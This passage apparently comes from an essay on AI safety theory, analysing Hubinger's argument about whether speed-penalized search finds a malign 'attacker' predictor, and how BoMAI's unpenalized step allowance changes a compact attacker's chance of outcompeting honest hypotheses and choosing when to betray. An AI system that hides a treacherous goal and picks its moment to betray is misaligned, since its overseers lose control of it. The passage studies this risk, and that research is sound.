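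Hubinger's argument doesn't show that the quick search would find an attacker. Whether it would depends on how common malign reasoners are among easily found predictors, which nobody in the debate estimated. But increasing k or lowering β would not rule it out, because both changes only strengthen the preference for the lowest total runtime, and the program with the lowest total may be the one with the wasteful predictor.

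BoMAI's allowance of n unpenalized steps partly avoids this problem. When one method works for every episode, a hypothesis can search for it thoroughly without penalty, and is penalized only for the steps it uses in each episode. An allowance of 10^20 steps would be enough for the compact attacker to invent A, but not enough to simulate the history of a universe. The compact attacker would then compete with A only on length and steps per episode, so the result would again depend on how many extra steps it needs to decide when to betray.
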